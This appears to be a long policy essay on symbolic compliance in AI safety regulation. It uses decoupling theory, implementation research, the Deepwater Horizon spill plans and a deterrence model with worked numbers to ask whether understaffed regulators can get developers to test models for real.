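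Share buybacks are a simple example of policy–practice decoupling. In the late 1980s, large American companies came under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many adopted plans to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac followed these programmes over six years in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* and found that some companies bought the shares, while others left the plans largely symbolic. An outsider could tell which companies had bought shares by comparing their announcements with their accounts.

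Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is now more common and more harmful. Demands for accountability make it harder to ignore a policy altogether, so organisations carry out policies whose effects nobody understands. They add staff and structures to monitor this work, they reform it repeatedly, and they often divert resources from their main goals.

Suppose an AI developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Skipping the test would be policy–practice decoupling, which an investigator could discover from computing logs or an employee who discloses it. The developer could also run every test on schedule but use questions that don't measure what an attacker needs to know, and an auditor would still find all the steps complete and the records in order.

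To detect the problem, the auditor would have to know how test scores relate to real-world danger. A carmaker can compare brake tests with accidents, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that kind of check, so specialists have to argue about whether the test resembles the threat. A few lawyers with the right to demand records could catch a developer that ran no tests, but catching one that ran useless tests takes scientists, access to the model and probably a second set of experiments.

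### Delay, refusal, poor work and capture

Delay and open refusal aren't symbolic compliance, because both leave an honest record. A late report is visibly missing, and when Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, it was clear that the company had not agreed to follow it. A developer that openly weakens its own promises isn't complying symbolically either, though such changes are common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that 75 percent of the changes it traced in AI safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. Symbolic compliance removes the warning that a missing report would give, so it can leave the public worse informed than if the organisation had produced nothing.

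Honest but poor work is much harder to distinguish from symbolic compliance, partly because intentions are hard to observe. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their stated policies for different reasons. Where firms left the response to local staff without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended, so such a gap does not prove deceit.

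Symbolic compliance differs from poor evaluation mainly in whether anyone was trying to find out the answer. An evaluator who uses a weak set-up and misses a dangerous ability has done poor work, and better tools or more time would help. They would make little difference to an office that exists to appear on an organisation chart. The distinction is less clear when an underfunded body knows that its tests can't detect the danger but keeps publishing reassuring results. Its staff may be sincere and hard-working, but the results are then symbolic.

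Symbolic compliance differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. A captured regulator can have plenty of money and expertise and know exactly how dangerous a product is, while symbolic compliance can develop under a completely loyal regulator that has no time to read what firms send it. The two often occur together, but extra funding is a sensible remedy only for the overworked regulator, since it may just help a captured one do more for the industry.

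### A working test

A useful sign of symbolic compliance is that the developer would have filed the same reassuring report whether its model was safe or dangerous. Such a report provides no evidence that the model is safe, however long it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and then receives a report that clears it. If the developer's process clears 95 of every 100 safe models and 90 of every 100 dangerous ones, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers the official's estimate only to about 9.5 percent. If the process instead cleared only 20 of every 100 dangerous models, and the same share of safe ones, the estimate would fall to about 2.3 percent.

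The two reports could be identical word for word, so reading one closely may not help. The official needs to know something about how it was produced, such as whether the tester has ever reported bad news, whether its reports on very different products differ, and whether it would report a dangerous ability if someone deliberately gave it a model known to have one.

Asking whether a report would have been different if the model were more dangerous covers both kinds of decoupling. A developer that never ran the test would have written the same report however dangerous the model was. A developer that ran a useless test would have reported any score honestly, but the score would not have depended on the danger. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4 look better by this standard, because they produced an unwelcome result and the company acted on it. The question doesn't cover what happens after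 the report is written, though, and an informative report can have no effect because nobody acts on it.

### Fantasy documents and the Deepwater Horizon

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle, and called them "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). They included plans to clean up a huge oil spill on open water, to evacuate Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and to move Americans out of the cities before a nuclear war. The planners had little or no relevant experience, so they compared the task with something familiar, such as evacuating people before a storm. The plans reassured the public, and often the planners themselves, that experts had the problem under control. Clarke did not think most of the planners were lying.

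On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 people and started an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, the federal offshore regulator, had approved BP's spill response plan for the Gulf. The plan listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife to protect, and it named as an expert contact a turtle specialist who had died in 2005. At a congressional hearing that June, Representative Edward Markey pointed out that three other oil companies had also included walruses in their Gulf plans.

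The plans clearly fail the test, because the companies filed much the same text for different wells with different risks. The walruses are the most memorable sign of this, but a plan with the correct animals could have been just as useless. BP's estimate of how much oil it could remove is more revealing. BP did not underestimate the possible size of a spill, since it had considered a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, several times the actual flow. But it told the regulator that it could skim and remove nearly 500,000 barrels a day, as the *Washington Post* reported in July 2010. Federal scientists later estimated that skimmers collected about 3 percent of the 4.9 million barrels released, or roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole spill. That is less than a third of what BP had said it could remove in a day.

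The regulator was short of people. An Interior Department review in September 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf. But these inspectors visited rigs and platforms, so hiring more of them would not necessarily have improved the review of plans in the office. A biologist could have spotted the walruses in the plan in an afternoon. There were also signs of regulatory capture, since the department's inspector general had found that staff at one Gulf district office had accepted gifts from oil companies.

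Better reviewers could have rejected the plan, but BP would still have lacked the equipment to seal a well 5,000 feet down. After the spill, the government required companies to show they had access to such equipment before drilling in deep water, and the industry built it, which partly solved the problem that had made the plan a fantasy.

### When the structure becomes real

Some researchers are more hopeful about structures that begin as symbols. An organisation that creates an office for show has to hire people to run it, and these people tend to believe in the work, know the rules and want their office to matter. Meyer and Rowan themselves noted that people who commit to an organisation's official picture of itself often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly.

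There is good evidence that such offices last. Dobbin and Sutton's *The Strength of a Weak State* found, in data on 279 organisations, that employment laws led employers to create departments for personnel, safety, benefits and equal opportunity. Managers later stopped associating these departments with the law and justified them on business grounds. According to Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, equal opportunity programmes survived the Reagan administration's cutbacks in enforcement in the early 1980s because the specialists who ran them had become a constituency inside the firm. They kept the programmes going by presenting them as diversity management.

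Survival is weaker evidence than results, and the work changed along with its name. According to Krieger and colleagues' summary of Edelman's research, managers broadened "diversity" to include matters such as styles of dress, which diluted the original aim of ending discrimination.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined the results of diversity programmes in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using three decades of data on 708 private workplaces. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to increase the share of women and minorities in management. Making particular people responsible for progress, through a full-time post, a committee or an affirmative action plan, did most. Training and other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had assigned this responsibility. The study supports the hopeful view, but only for offices whose staff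 had a definite goal and were accountable for meeting it.

A government agency can change in the same way. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a post-communist country's agency that had adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show. To keep up appearances, it had to recruit people trained to operate the system. The recruits believed in the system, and as they gained influence, the agency began using it to allocate money.

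## What implementation research says about scarce resources

Implementation research is the branch of political science that studies what happens to a policy after a government adopts it. It developed in the United States in the early 1970s, after the anti-poverty and education programmes of the 1960s had disappointed many of their supporters. Researchers first set out to explain why a policy that had money and goodwill could still achieve nothing.

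Implementation research is an awkward guide to unfunded mandates. In *The Policy Implementation Process*, Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) wrote that implementation takes place "only after legislation has been passed and funds committed". By that definition, an unfunded duty to test AI systems hasn't reached the stage that the field studies. But the research shows how much can go wrong even when money isn't the problem, and later work in the field closely examined officials who had far too much work.

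### Oakland and the seventy agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), the field's best-known book, follows the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency that in 1966 promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works and business loans. The agency hoped to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed black residents. Three years later it had spent only a small part of the money and created few of the jobs.

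Hardly anyone had opposed the programme. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed "the complexity of joint action", according to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on their book. Federal offices, the city, its port and local employers all had to agree many times, and then keep to their agreements.

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 such agreements, or clearances. If each has a 99 percent chance of going through, the chance that all 70 do is 0.99^70, or about 49 percent. So a programme that almost everybody favours at every step has roughly an even chance of completion. If the chance at each step is 95 percent, the chance of completion falls below 3 percent.

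Multiplying the chances like this assumes that no clearance affects another and that a refusal is final. In practice, officials ask again after a refusal, and if the second request also has a 99 percent chance of approval, each clearance succeeds 99.99 percent of the time and the whole programme more than 99 percent of the time. Officials also bundle decisions. If they group the clearances into ten packages of seven, and each package has a 99 percent chance, the programme has about a 90 percent chance.

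The political scientist Bowen relaxed the independence assumption in the early 1980s and reached much more hopeful conclusions. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found that the result depends on the assumptions and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The 49 percent figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how small risks add up, not as an estimate of how often programmes fail.

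The idea behind the calculation, that a program gets harder to carry out as it needs more consents, has held up better than the calculation itself. California's coastal commissions, set up in the 1970s to control building along the shore, were much better at protecting scenic views than at getting the public onto the beach. They could protect a view under their own legal authority, but opening a path to the beach required the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. CAISI has a similar problem because it depends on developers' consent, and a bigger budget wouldn't change that. The EU's AI Office can compel access, so it needs fewer consents and would probably get more testing out of the same money.

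### Six conditions, and the place of money

The coastal commissions come from a second wave of research, which compared programmes in order to find out what the successful ones had in common. Sabatier and Mazmanian (1980), in *Implementation of Public Policy*, reviewed the early studies and proposed a framework. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, sets out its six conditions for carrying out a law effectively:

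- clear and consistent objectives;
- a sound theory of how the officials' powers will bring about the result;
- a legal structure that encourages compliance, with few points where somebody can block the programme, adequate penalties and incentives, and a sympathetic agency in charge;
- committed and skilful officials;
- lasting support from interest groups, the legislature and the executive;
- no social or economic change that seriously undermines the support or the theory.

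Sabatier treats money as part of the legal structure rather than as a separate item on the list. Adequate financial resources are mentioned among the things shared by the two most successful cases, the coastal commissions (at least in their early years) and Britain's Open University, which teaches adults at a distance.

Sabatier counted 24 cases in which researchers had applied the framework by 1986. The support of the agency in charge mattered most consistently. Sabatier admitted that the first condition, clear and consistent objectives, had been a mistake, because hardly any programme has them, even after a decade. The other five conditions had all been important in many cases.

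For AI testing, the second condition looks the hardest to meet. American air pollution authorities were better at cleaning up car exhaust than at getting people to drive less, because they understood exhaust better and had more control over it. AI evaluators lack that understanding because test scores are an imperfect measure of real-world danger.

The list rests on only 24 cases, too few to test all 64 possible combinations of six conditions that can each be present or absent. The most successful programmes also had nearly every advantage at once: money, legal authority, friendly officials and a good plan. Legislators who really want a programme tend to provide all of these, so a generous budget may be a sign of political support as much as a cause of success, and the 24 cases cannot distinguish between these explanations.

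The choice of cases is a further weakness. Most of the early American studies examined a single programme and reached very gloomy conclusions, but researchers are more likely to study a conspicuous failure than a programme that is quietly working. Sabatier and Mazmanian picked only seven of the 24 cases themselves, which gives some protection against choosing the ones that suited them. A more recent casebook, *Great Policy Successes* (2019), helps redress the balance, but collecting only successes, like collecting only failures, can't show what sets the two apart.

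Judgments of a programme also depend on how long researchers follow it. Early studies typically covered about four years, while Sabatier and Mazmanian encouraged researchers to look at ten. Evaluators first judged federal aid for educating poor children a failure, but it looked more successful over the longer period because its supporters learned from the bad evaluations and got the law strengthened. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so a harsh judgment on it now could easily be premature. But ten years is a very long time to wait for a body that is supposed to catch dangerous models.

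### How overloaded officials cope

Unlike Sabatier and Mazmanian, who started from the law, Michael Lipsky started from the workers who carry it out. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) describes teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and legal aid lawyers who had far more work than they could do properly and a good deal of freedom in how they did it. Lipsky thought that most of them were reasonably dedicated. They developed habits to cope with the workload, and these habits became the policy that the public actually received, whatever the statute required.

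One habit was rationing. A free public service can't limit demand by raising its price, so it makes people wait, fill in forms or turn up at awkward hours. A welfare office in New York City shut its doors at noon because it already had as many Medicaid applicants as its staff could handle that day. Housing inspectors in Boston learned to phone complainants when nobody was likely to be home, and after three failed attempts they could drop the case.

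An office that receives risk assessments from AI developers can't refuse them, but it can review them less closely. A reviewer might read the summary and skip the technical appendices, or send one round of questions and close the file when an answer arrives, even a poor one. As with the Boston inspectors' three calls, the record would show that the reviewer had followed the procedure.

Overloaded officials also turn individual judgments into routines. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) describes big-city judges who handled tens of thousands of cases a year and set bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background, because clearing the docket had become the main aim. Even legal aid lawyers, who saw themselves as champions of the poor, ran their interviews from standard forms. In a study of two of their offices, lawyers interrupted clients 10.4 times in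 an average 35-minute interview, while clients interrupted lawyers 3.8 times. Because the lawyers asked about little beyond the usual categories, they found that most clients fitted them.

A reviewer working from a checklist confirms that a risk filing has sections on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and never asks about a danger that the checklist leaves out. Lipsky gives an example of how categories shape findings. In one year Boston's schools put 4,000 pupils in classes for children with intellectual disabilities and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed, although specialists would have expected roughly equal numbers. The city had no classes for emotionally disturbed children. Similarly, a testing centre with excellent cyber tests and very few biological ones would probably report mostly cyber risks, and readers might wrongly conclude that the biological risks were small.

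Overloaded officials may also choose the easy cases, a practice called "creaming". According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Lipsky compared it to battlefield triage, with officials picking the clients who seem most promising. *Cream-skimming at the frontline* (2022) argued that officials often can't tell directly who will succeed, so they go by how well a client handles information and paperwork. If a supervisor counts completed reviews, an AI reviewer has good reason to take a minor update to a familiar model before a new and strange one. The reviewer may also go easier on a developer with a polished compliance department, though polish is weak evidence that a model is safe.

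Lipsky uses "rubber-stamping" for a related shortcut, in which an official adopts someone else's judgment to avoid making an independent one. Judges did this when they accepted employers' grievance procedures without asking whether the procedures worked. A reviewer of AI filings could do it by adopting the conclusion of the developer or of an assessor the developer had hired.

Lipsky doubted that hiring more people would fix such an office, because demand for a free service tends to grow until it uses up any new supply. When engineers added lanes to the Long Island Expressway to relieve congestion, more people drove and the traffic jams came back. In a welfare or legal aid office, new workers take over files that colleagues had been neglecting, so the office helps more clients but spends no more time on each. Managers encourage this because they can count clients much more easily than they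 can measure quality.

Lipsky's pessimism applies only partly to AI testing. He was writing about enormous shortages. By one estimate, America's poor needed 49,000 lawyers at the end of the 1960s and had about 4,000. CAISSI's shortfall is also large relative to its budget, but it is small for a national government. There are also only a few frontier developers, and adding staff to review their filings wouldn't create more of them. The more likely danger is that legislators would give a larger office more duties, so that each filing would get the same hurried reading as before.

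If these habits take hold in an AI office, they may draw fewer complaints than they do in the services Lipsky studied. A family that gets poor service from a welfare office knows it and can complain. A developer whose filing is only skimmed has no reason to complain, and the people a dangerous model might harm don't know how carefully the reviewer read it. Lipsky based his theory on observing American city services, though, and he tells readers to expect exceptions.

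### What the staffing numbers show

The best quantitative evidence comes from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks other agencies' draft regulations and the economic analysis behind them. Its work is fairly close to reviewing AI risk filings because, like an AI regulator, it is a small group of specialists reading long technical documents from much larger organisations that want a favourable answer.

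OIRA had 77 staff when it began reviewing regulations in 1981 and 38 in 2013, according to congressional testimony by Williams (2016), of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The 2013 figure is about the size of the AI Office's safety unit today. Employment in the regulatory agencies nearly doubled between 1980 and 2016, from 146,000 to 280,000. Williams also points out that 92 percent of the more than 37,000 regulations issued in the decade to 2014 never went through OIRA. The Mercatus Center favours tighter control of regulation, and the 92 percent figure makes the shortage look worse than it was, because since 1993 OIRA has had to review only rules classed as significant.

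Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, used data on more than 22,000 regulations to test whether political factors, staffing and workload affected how long OIRA's reviews took. Political factors mattered, but reviews also took longer when the office was understaffed and overworked. At those times, the president was less able to speed up reviews of priority rules.

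The sample size of 22,000 rules is a little misleading. All the rules went through one office, whose staff numbers changed slowly, so the study has far fewer separate observations of staffing than of rules. The effect of staffing is also hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed over the same years, such as the complexity of the rules.

The length of a review is also a poor guide to its quality. A file can spend three months at OIRA because an analyst is disputing the agency's numbers or because nobody has opened it. *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (Roll Call, 2013), by two Mercatus researchers, reported that longer OIRA reviews were associated with better analysis by the agencies. That doesn't mean cutting OIRA's staff would improve the analysis, even though Bolton and colleagues found that reviews take longer when the office has fewer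 staff. Neither study shows how carefully a short-staffed office reads.

Another reason to be careful in applying this to AI is that outsiders may not notice a shortage of reviewers. An agency generally can't issue a significant rule until OIRA finishes its review, so a shortage there causes delays that everyone involved notices. A developer in California can release a model as soon as it has published its own report, and a developer in Europe doesn't need the AI Office's permission first. Because neither has to wait for a reviewer, a shortage can lead to less thorough checks instead of delays.

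Staff numbers also don't measure experience or reputation. *Beyond Structure and Process*, a history of OIRA based on archival documents, attributes the office's effectiveness less to President Reagan's 1981 order than to a decade of earlier experiments with regulatory review and to Reagan's continued investment in the office, which built its staff capacity and reputation. CAISSI has had little chance to build either because of its name changes and departing officials.

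OIRA may not be typical. The law professor Bednar (2025), using new measures of how well federal agencies can make policy, found that their capacity varies more than people often assume. The choice of agency therefore matters. Two legislatures could pass the same testing law with the same budget and get quite different results if one assigned the work to an office that already had scientists and the other to an office that had to hire them first.

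### Where money decides the outcome

In 1995, Matland tried to reconcile the researchers who started from the law with those who started from the front line. He argued that each group was right about some policies, depending on the policy's ambiguity (how unclear its goals and methods are) and conflict (how strongly the people involved disagree about them). Each can be high or low, which gives four types of policy, and a different factor decides the outcome in each type.

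| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Administrative implementation: resources decide | Political implementation: power decides |
| **High ambiguity** | Experimental implementation: local conditions and the people who take part decide | Symbolic implementation: the strength of local coalitions decides |

Resources are decisive in only one cell, where everyone knows what to do and nobody objects. In a campaign to deliver a proven vaccine, for example, the result depends mostly on having enough money and staff. When the goal is clear but people are fighting over it, the stronger side wins. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos 2016), a study of Greek higher education, likewise attributes outcomes to political power when a contested policy is clear and to local coalitions when it's vague.

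The duties in the new AI laws fall into different cells. Publishing a safety framework is an administrative task, since the law specifies what the document must cover and large developers can easily afford it. The documents should therefore appear more or less on time, but so far we can infer very little from their publication about whether anyone is testing well.

Finding out whether a model could cause a catastrophe is much more ambiguous. There is no agreed method for measuring the risk that a model will escape human control, and no agreed level at which that risk becomes unacceptable. Conflict is low at first because no developer wants a catastrophe. That puts the task in the experimental cell, where results should vary between developers, depending on who does the testing and how seriously their colleagues take it.

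Conflict rises once a test result threatens to delay a release or cost a developer a lot of money. The task then moves into the symbolic cell, and a vague standard helps those who want to release, because they can read almost any result as acceptable. The outcome would depend on whether the people who want to stop, such as a developer's safety staff and the officials they deal with, are stronger than those who want to ship. Matland's ambiguity covers methods as well as aims, so unclear testing methods keep catastrophic-risk testing out of the political cell, where some would put it because the aim of preventing mass deaths is clear.

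On this reading, money for more reviewers would do less than its advocates hope. Money could still help by funding research to reduce a policy's ambiguity, which the grid treats as fixed. The method for testing cyber capability is already fairly clear. A tester can build a practice network and see whether a model breaks into it, so more staff and computing power would produce more answers. For loss of control, much of any new budget would first have to go to working out what to measure.

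## How rarely checked duties make paperwork the cheaper choice

When reviewers are scarce, a developer that expects nobody to read its filing closely has less reason to do the work behind it. Economists have analysed law-breaking this way since 1968, when Gary Becker published a paper treating offenders as people who weigh what they gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. The same reasoning gives a rough idea of when a developer will test a model properly and when it will just file the paperwork.

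### The developer's choice

Suppose a law requires a developer to evaluate each new model and file a report. The developer can run a real evaluation at cost C, or write a plausible report without one at a lower cost, k. Its decision also depends on four other quantities:

- p, the probability that the regulator gives the filing a substantive review, meaning a check of whether it is true and not just complete;
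- d, the probability that such a review detects an empty filing;
- F, the penalty for an empty filing;
- L, what the developer gains from a real evaluation anyway, through fewer accidents, less legal liability and a better reputation.

The paper route costs k plus the expected penalty, which is p × d × F. The real evaluation costs C, less the benefit L. The developer therefore evaluates in earnest when

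C − k < p·d·F + L

The left side is what the developer saves by filing paperwork instead of testing, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by doing so. Because p, d and F are multiplied together, their product is zero if any one of them is zero. If nobody reviews the filings, even a billion-dollar fine adds nothing to the right side, and the developer's only reason to test is its own interest, L.

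A developer can come to substitute paperwork for evaluation without anyone comparing the costs or deciding to deceive anyone. If a manager trims the evaluation budget every year and the regulator never asks a hard question, the result will be much the same as if the manager had planned it.

California's SB 53 depends heavily on p and d. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The state's Office of Emergency Services has at least begun to recruit people who know the subject, including one of that report's writers. But a developer deciding how much to spend on its next evaluation will want to know how many filings these people can review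 in a year.

### Four reviewers or thirty-six

The chance of a substantive review depends on staffing in a simple way:

p = review hours available ÷ (number of filings × hours per review), up to a maximum of 1

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers submit 20 filings a year, and a substantive review takes 1,500 hours. Each staff member has 750 hours a year for reviews, with the rest going to meetings, training, rule-writing and correspondence. Reviewing every filing would take 30,000 hours, or 40 staff. Four staff can review two filings a year, so p is 0.1, while 36 staff can review 18, so p is 0.9. A review catches an empty filing half the time (d = 0.5), and a real evaluation costs $2 million more than a paper one.

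California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU's ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide turnover comes to €900 million for a developer with a turnover of €30 billion. If the regulator always imposes the maximum, the developer's expected penalty for an empty filing is as follows:

| Review staff | Chance of review (p) | Chance of detection (p × d) | Expected penalty, $1 million cap | Expected penalty, €900 million fine |
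|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $50,000 | €45 million |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.45 | $450,000 | €405 million |

Under the $1 million cap, paperwork is the cheaper choice unless L exceeds $1.95 million with four staff or $1.55 million with 36, so hiring 32 more reviewers hardly changes the decision. Even if the regulator reviewed every filing and caught every empty one, the expected penalty would be only $1 million, half of what the developer saves. Under New York's $3 million maximum for later violations, the expected penalty would exceed the saving only if the regulator caught more than two-thirds of empty filings.

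The cap could matter less than it seems, because it applies to each violation and a court might find several false statements in one report. With 36 staff, five violations per empty report would make testing the cheaper choice, but with four staff it would take more than 40.

Getting caught can also cost a developer more than the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar formula for firms that hold personal data, but treats L as a further loss that comes only with detection. Raising the chance of detection increases both the expected fine and the expected loss, while raising the fine increases only the expected fine, so detection has the stronger effect. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in business if the public learned that its safety report was empty. With California's fine added, its expected cost would be $550,000 with four reviewers and $4.95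 million with 36. Adding staff would then be enough to make an empty report the more expensive choice despite the low cap on fines, provided that the regulator publishes its findings and customers care about them.

### Whether firms believe in a large fine

Four reviewers appear to be enough to deter empty filings if the developer expects the EU's maximum fine. At one dollar to the euro, the expected penalty of €45 million is more than 20 times what the developer saves. That penalty assumes the Commission would impose the full fine every time it caught an empty filing, which the developer may doubt. With four reviewers, the developer would test in earnest if it put the chance of a full fine after detection above about 4.4 percent, and with 36 reviewers that threshold would fall to 0.5 percent.

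A developer has several reasons to doubt that these thresholds are as easy to meet as they look. The 3 percent figure is a ceiling, and an ordinary fine could be far smaller. The developer might also avoid a fine altogether by offering commitments.

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law for very large online platforms, is mixed evidence. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. This is an informed observer's impression, without data on what the platforms changed. The team enforcing the platform law also had more people than the AI Office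 and years of experience in competition cases.

Staffing affects the chance of review and also whether developers believe the threat of a fine, because someone has to build the case. In the example, four reviewers have 3,000 hours a year between them, and one contested case against a developer with good lawyers could use all of that time. The other 19 filings would then go unread, or the office would avoid starting the case. A large fine can make up for a small staff only if developers think the staff could finish a case.

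### More reviews or better ones

A regulator could also divide its four reviewers' time evenly, giving all 20 filings 150 hours each instead of giving two of them 1,500 hours each. That would raise p, the chance that a filing is reviewed, to 1. But it would lower d, the chance that a review catches an empty filing, because a reviewer with a tenth of the time will miss more. If d fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the overall chance of catching an empty filing would be unchanged. Short reviews make sense if the typical empty filing reports tests that the developer plainly never ran. A few long reviews would work better if the developer ran the tests but designed them badly.

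*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving detection or choosing targets better rather than hiring more auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and catches 80 percent of the deficiencies in the controls inspected. The chance of catching any given deficiency is therefore 32 percent in one audit and about 69 percent over three annual audits. Automated checks can raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost. For AI filings, software could probably confirm that a test ran on the stated model and on the stated date, but not that the test measured anything useful.

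Annual repetition deters less than these figures suggest. With four reviewers in the AI example, a developer that files only paperwork for three years in a row has a 14 percent chance of being caught at least once, and it expects to save up to $6 million over that period.

### What happened when inspectors came

Most evidence on how firms respond to inspections comes from industries other than AI. It is hard to gather because inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. Injury rates tend to fall after a spike even without a visit, so comparing rates before and after an inspection makes inspections look more effective than they are.

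California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The margins of error are wide, from 2 to 18 percent for injuries and from 8 to 51 percent for costs. Inspected firms were no more likely to close than the others. Levine told Congress in 2012 that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

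Levine called the design a "gold standard" randomised trial, which is a little generous. A US Department of Labor review rates the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. But the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so the matching probably did not produce the whole effect.

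The study is better evidence that visits help than that the inequality holds. In the inequality, p·d·F affects every firm through the threat of a review, before any reviewer arrives. Firms in both of the study's groups faced that threat, so comparing the groups cannot show its effect, as Levine acknowledged.

Levine's testimony includes some evidence about the threat of fines. In the late 1980s, OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, presumably because plants that had escaped the fines started recording injuries they had previously left out. Something else may have caused the increase, but the inequality predicts it when a fine is large and firms have just seen the regulator impose it. A rise in reported AI incidents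 after a crackdown could likewise be a good sign, if it comes from more complete reporting.

The savings from the Cal/OSHA inspections are harder to fit into the inequality. Levine estimated that each inspection saved the employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, though most of that estimate rests on an insurer's survey of executives about indirect costs such as lost production. A firm with that much to gain should have made the improvements without a visit. The improvements may have cost more than they saved, since the study did not measure safety spending directly. Managers may also have underestimated L until an inspector pointed out the hazard, and Levine lists information from the inspector among the possible explanations. If so, a good reviewer of AI filings could help an honest developer by telling it that its tests were weak.

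### Why doubling inspections in Gujarat did so little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with a much less encouraging result. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. The plants improved their compliance with pollution limits only slightly.

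Duflo and colleagues attributed the weak effect of doubling p to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own choices did. To separate the effect of the number of inspections from that of the choice of plants, they built a model in which the regulator receives an imperfect signal of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors accordingly. They estimated that half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

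So p is an average, and the chance of review can differ greatly between firms. In the example with four AI reviewers, the average chance is 0.1. If the office could narrow its suspicions to four developers and review two of them each year, the chance would be 0.5 for those four and zero for the rest. The four suspects would have a much stronger reason to test, but the other developers would have no reason beyond L, so the office would probably want to reserve a few reviews to assign at random.

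Targeting needs some way of telling who is likely to be cheating. The federal OSHA programme that Arnold Ventures describes in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* picks out workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. AI regulators have no such record to go on, because the catastrophes that concern them have not happened. They could use reported incidents, tips from employees, and sudden drops in the amount of testing a developer discloses, but a careful developer may report more incidents than a careless one. Even in Gujarat, where inspectors could measure what came out of a chimney, Duflo and colleagues found the regulator's information on pollution poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. (The plants' private auditors, the subject of a separate experiment by the same researchers, were one source of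 bad information.)

The results in California and Gujarat may also differ because the harm falls on different people. An injured worker costs the employer money through insurance and lost production, so L is substantial and one visit may be enough to make a manager act. Smoke mostly harms the neighbours, so L is close to zero and the plant's behaviour depends on the penalty. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also differed in their industries, legal systems and numbers of earlier visits. If the explanation is right, catastrophic risk from AI is more like the smoke, since most of the victims would be outside the company.

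### When self-regulation is real

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which firms keep their promises to police themselves, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

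The result on surveillance fits the inequality, but the one on threats does not, because a bigger or more certain penalty should always make real compliance more attractive. Short and Toffel explain the result on threats by motivation. A facility that volunteers may believe in the commitment, whereas one under threat may only want to end the threat, and a symbolic commitment can be enough to do that. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten the facilities they already suspect, which may have been the least willing or able to change. Short and Toffel accounted for past compliance, but they could not assign threats at random.

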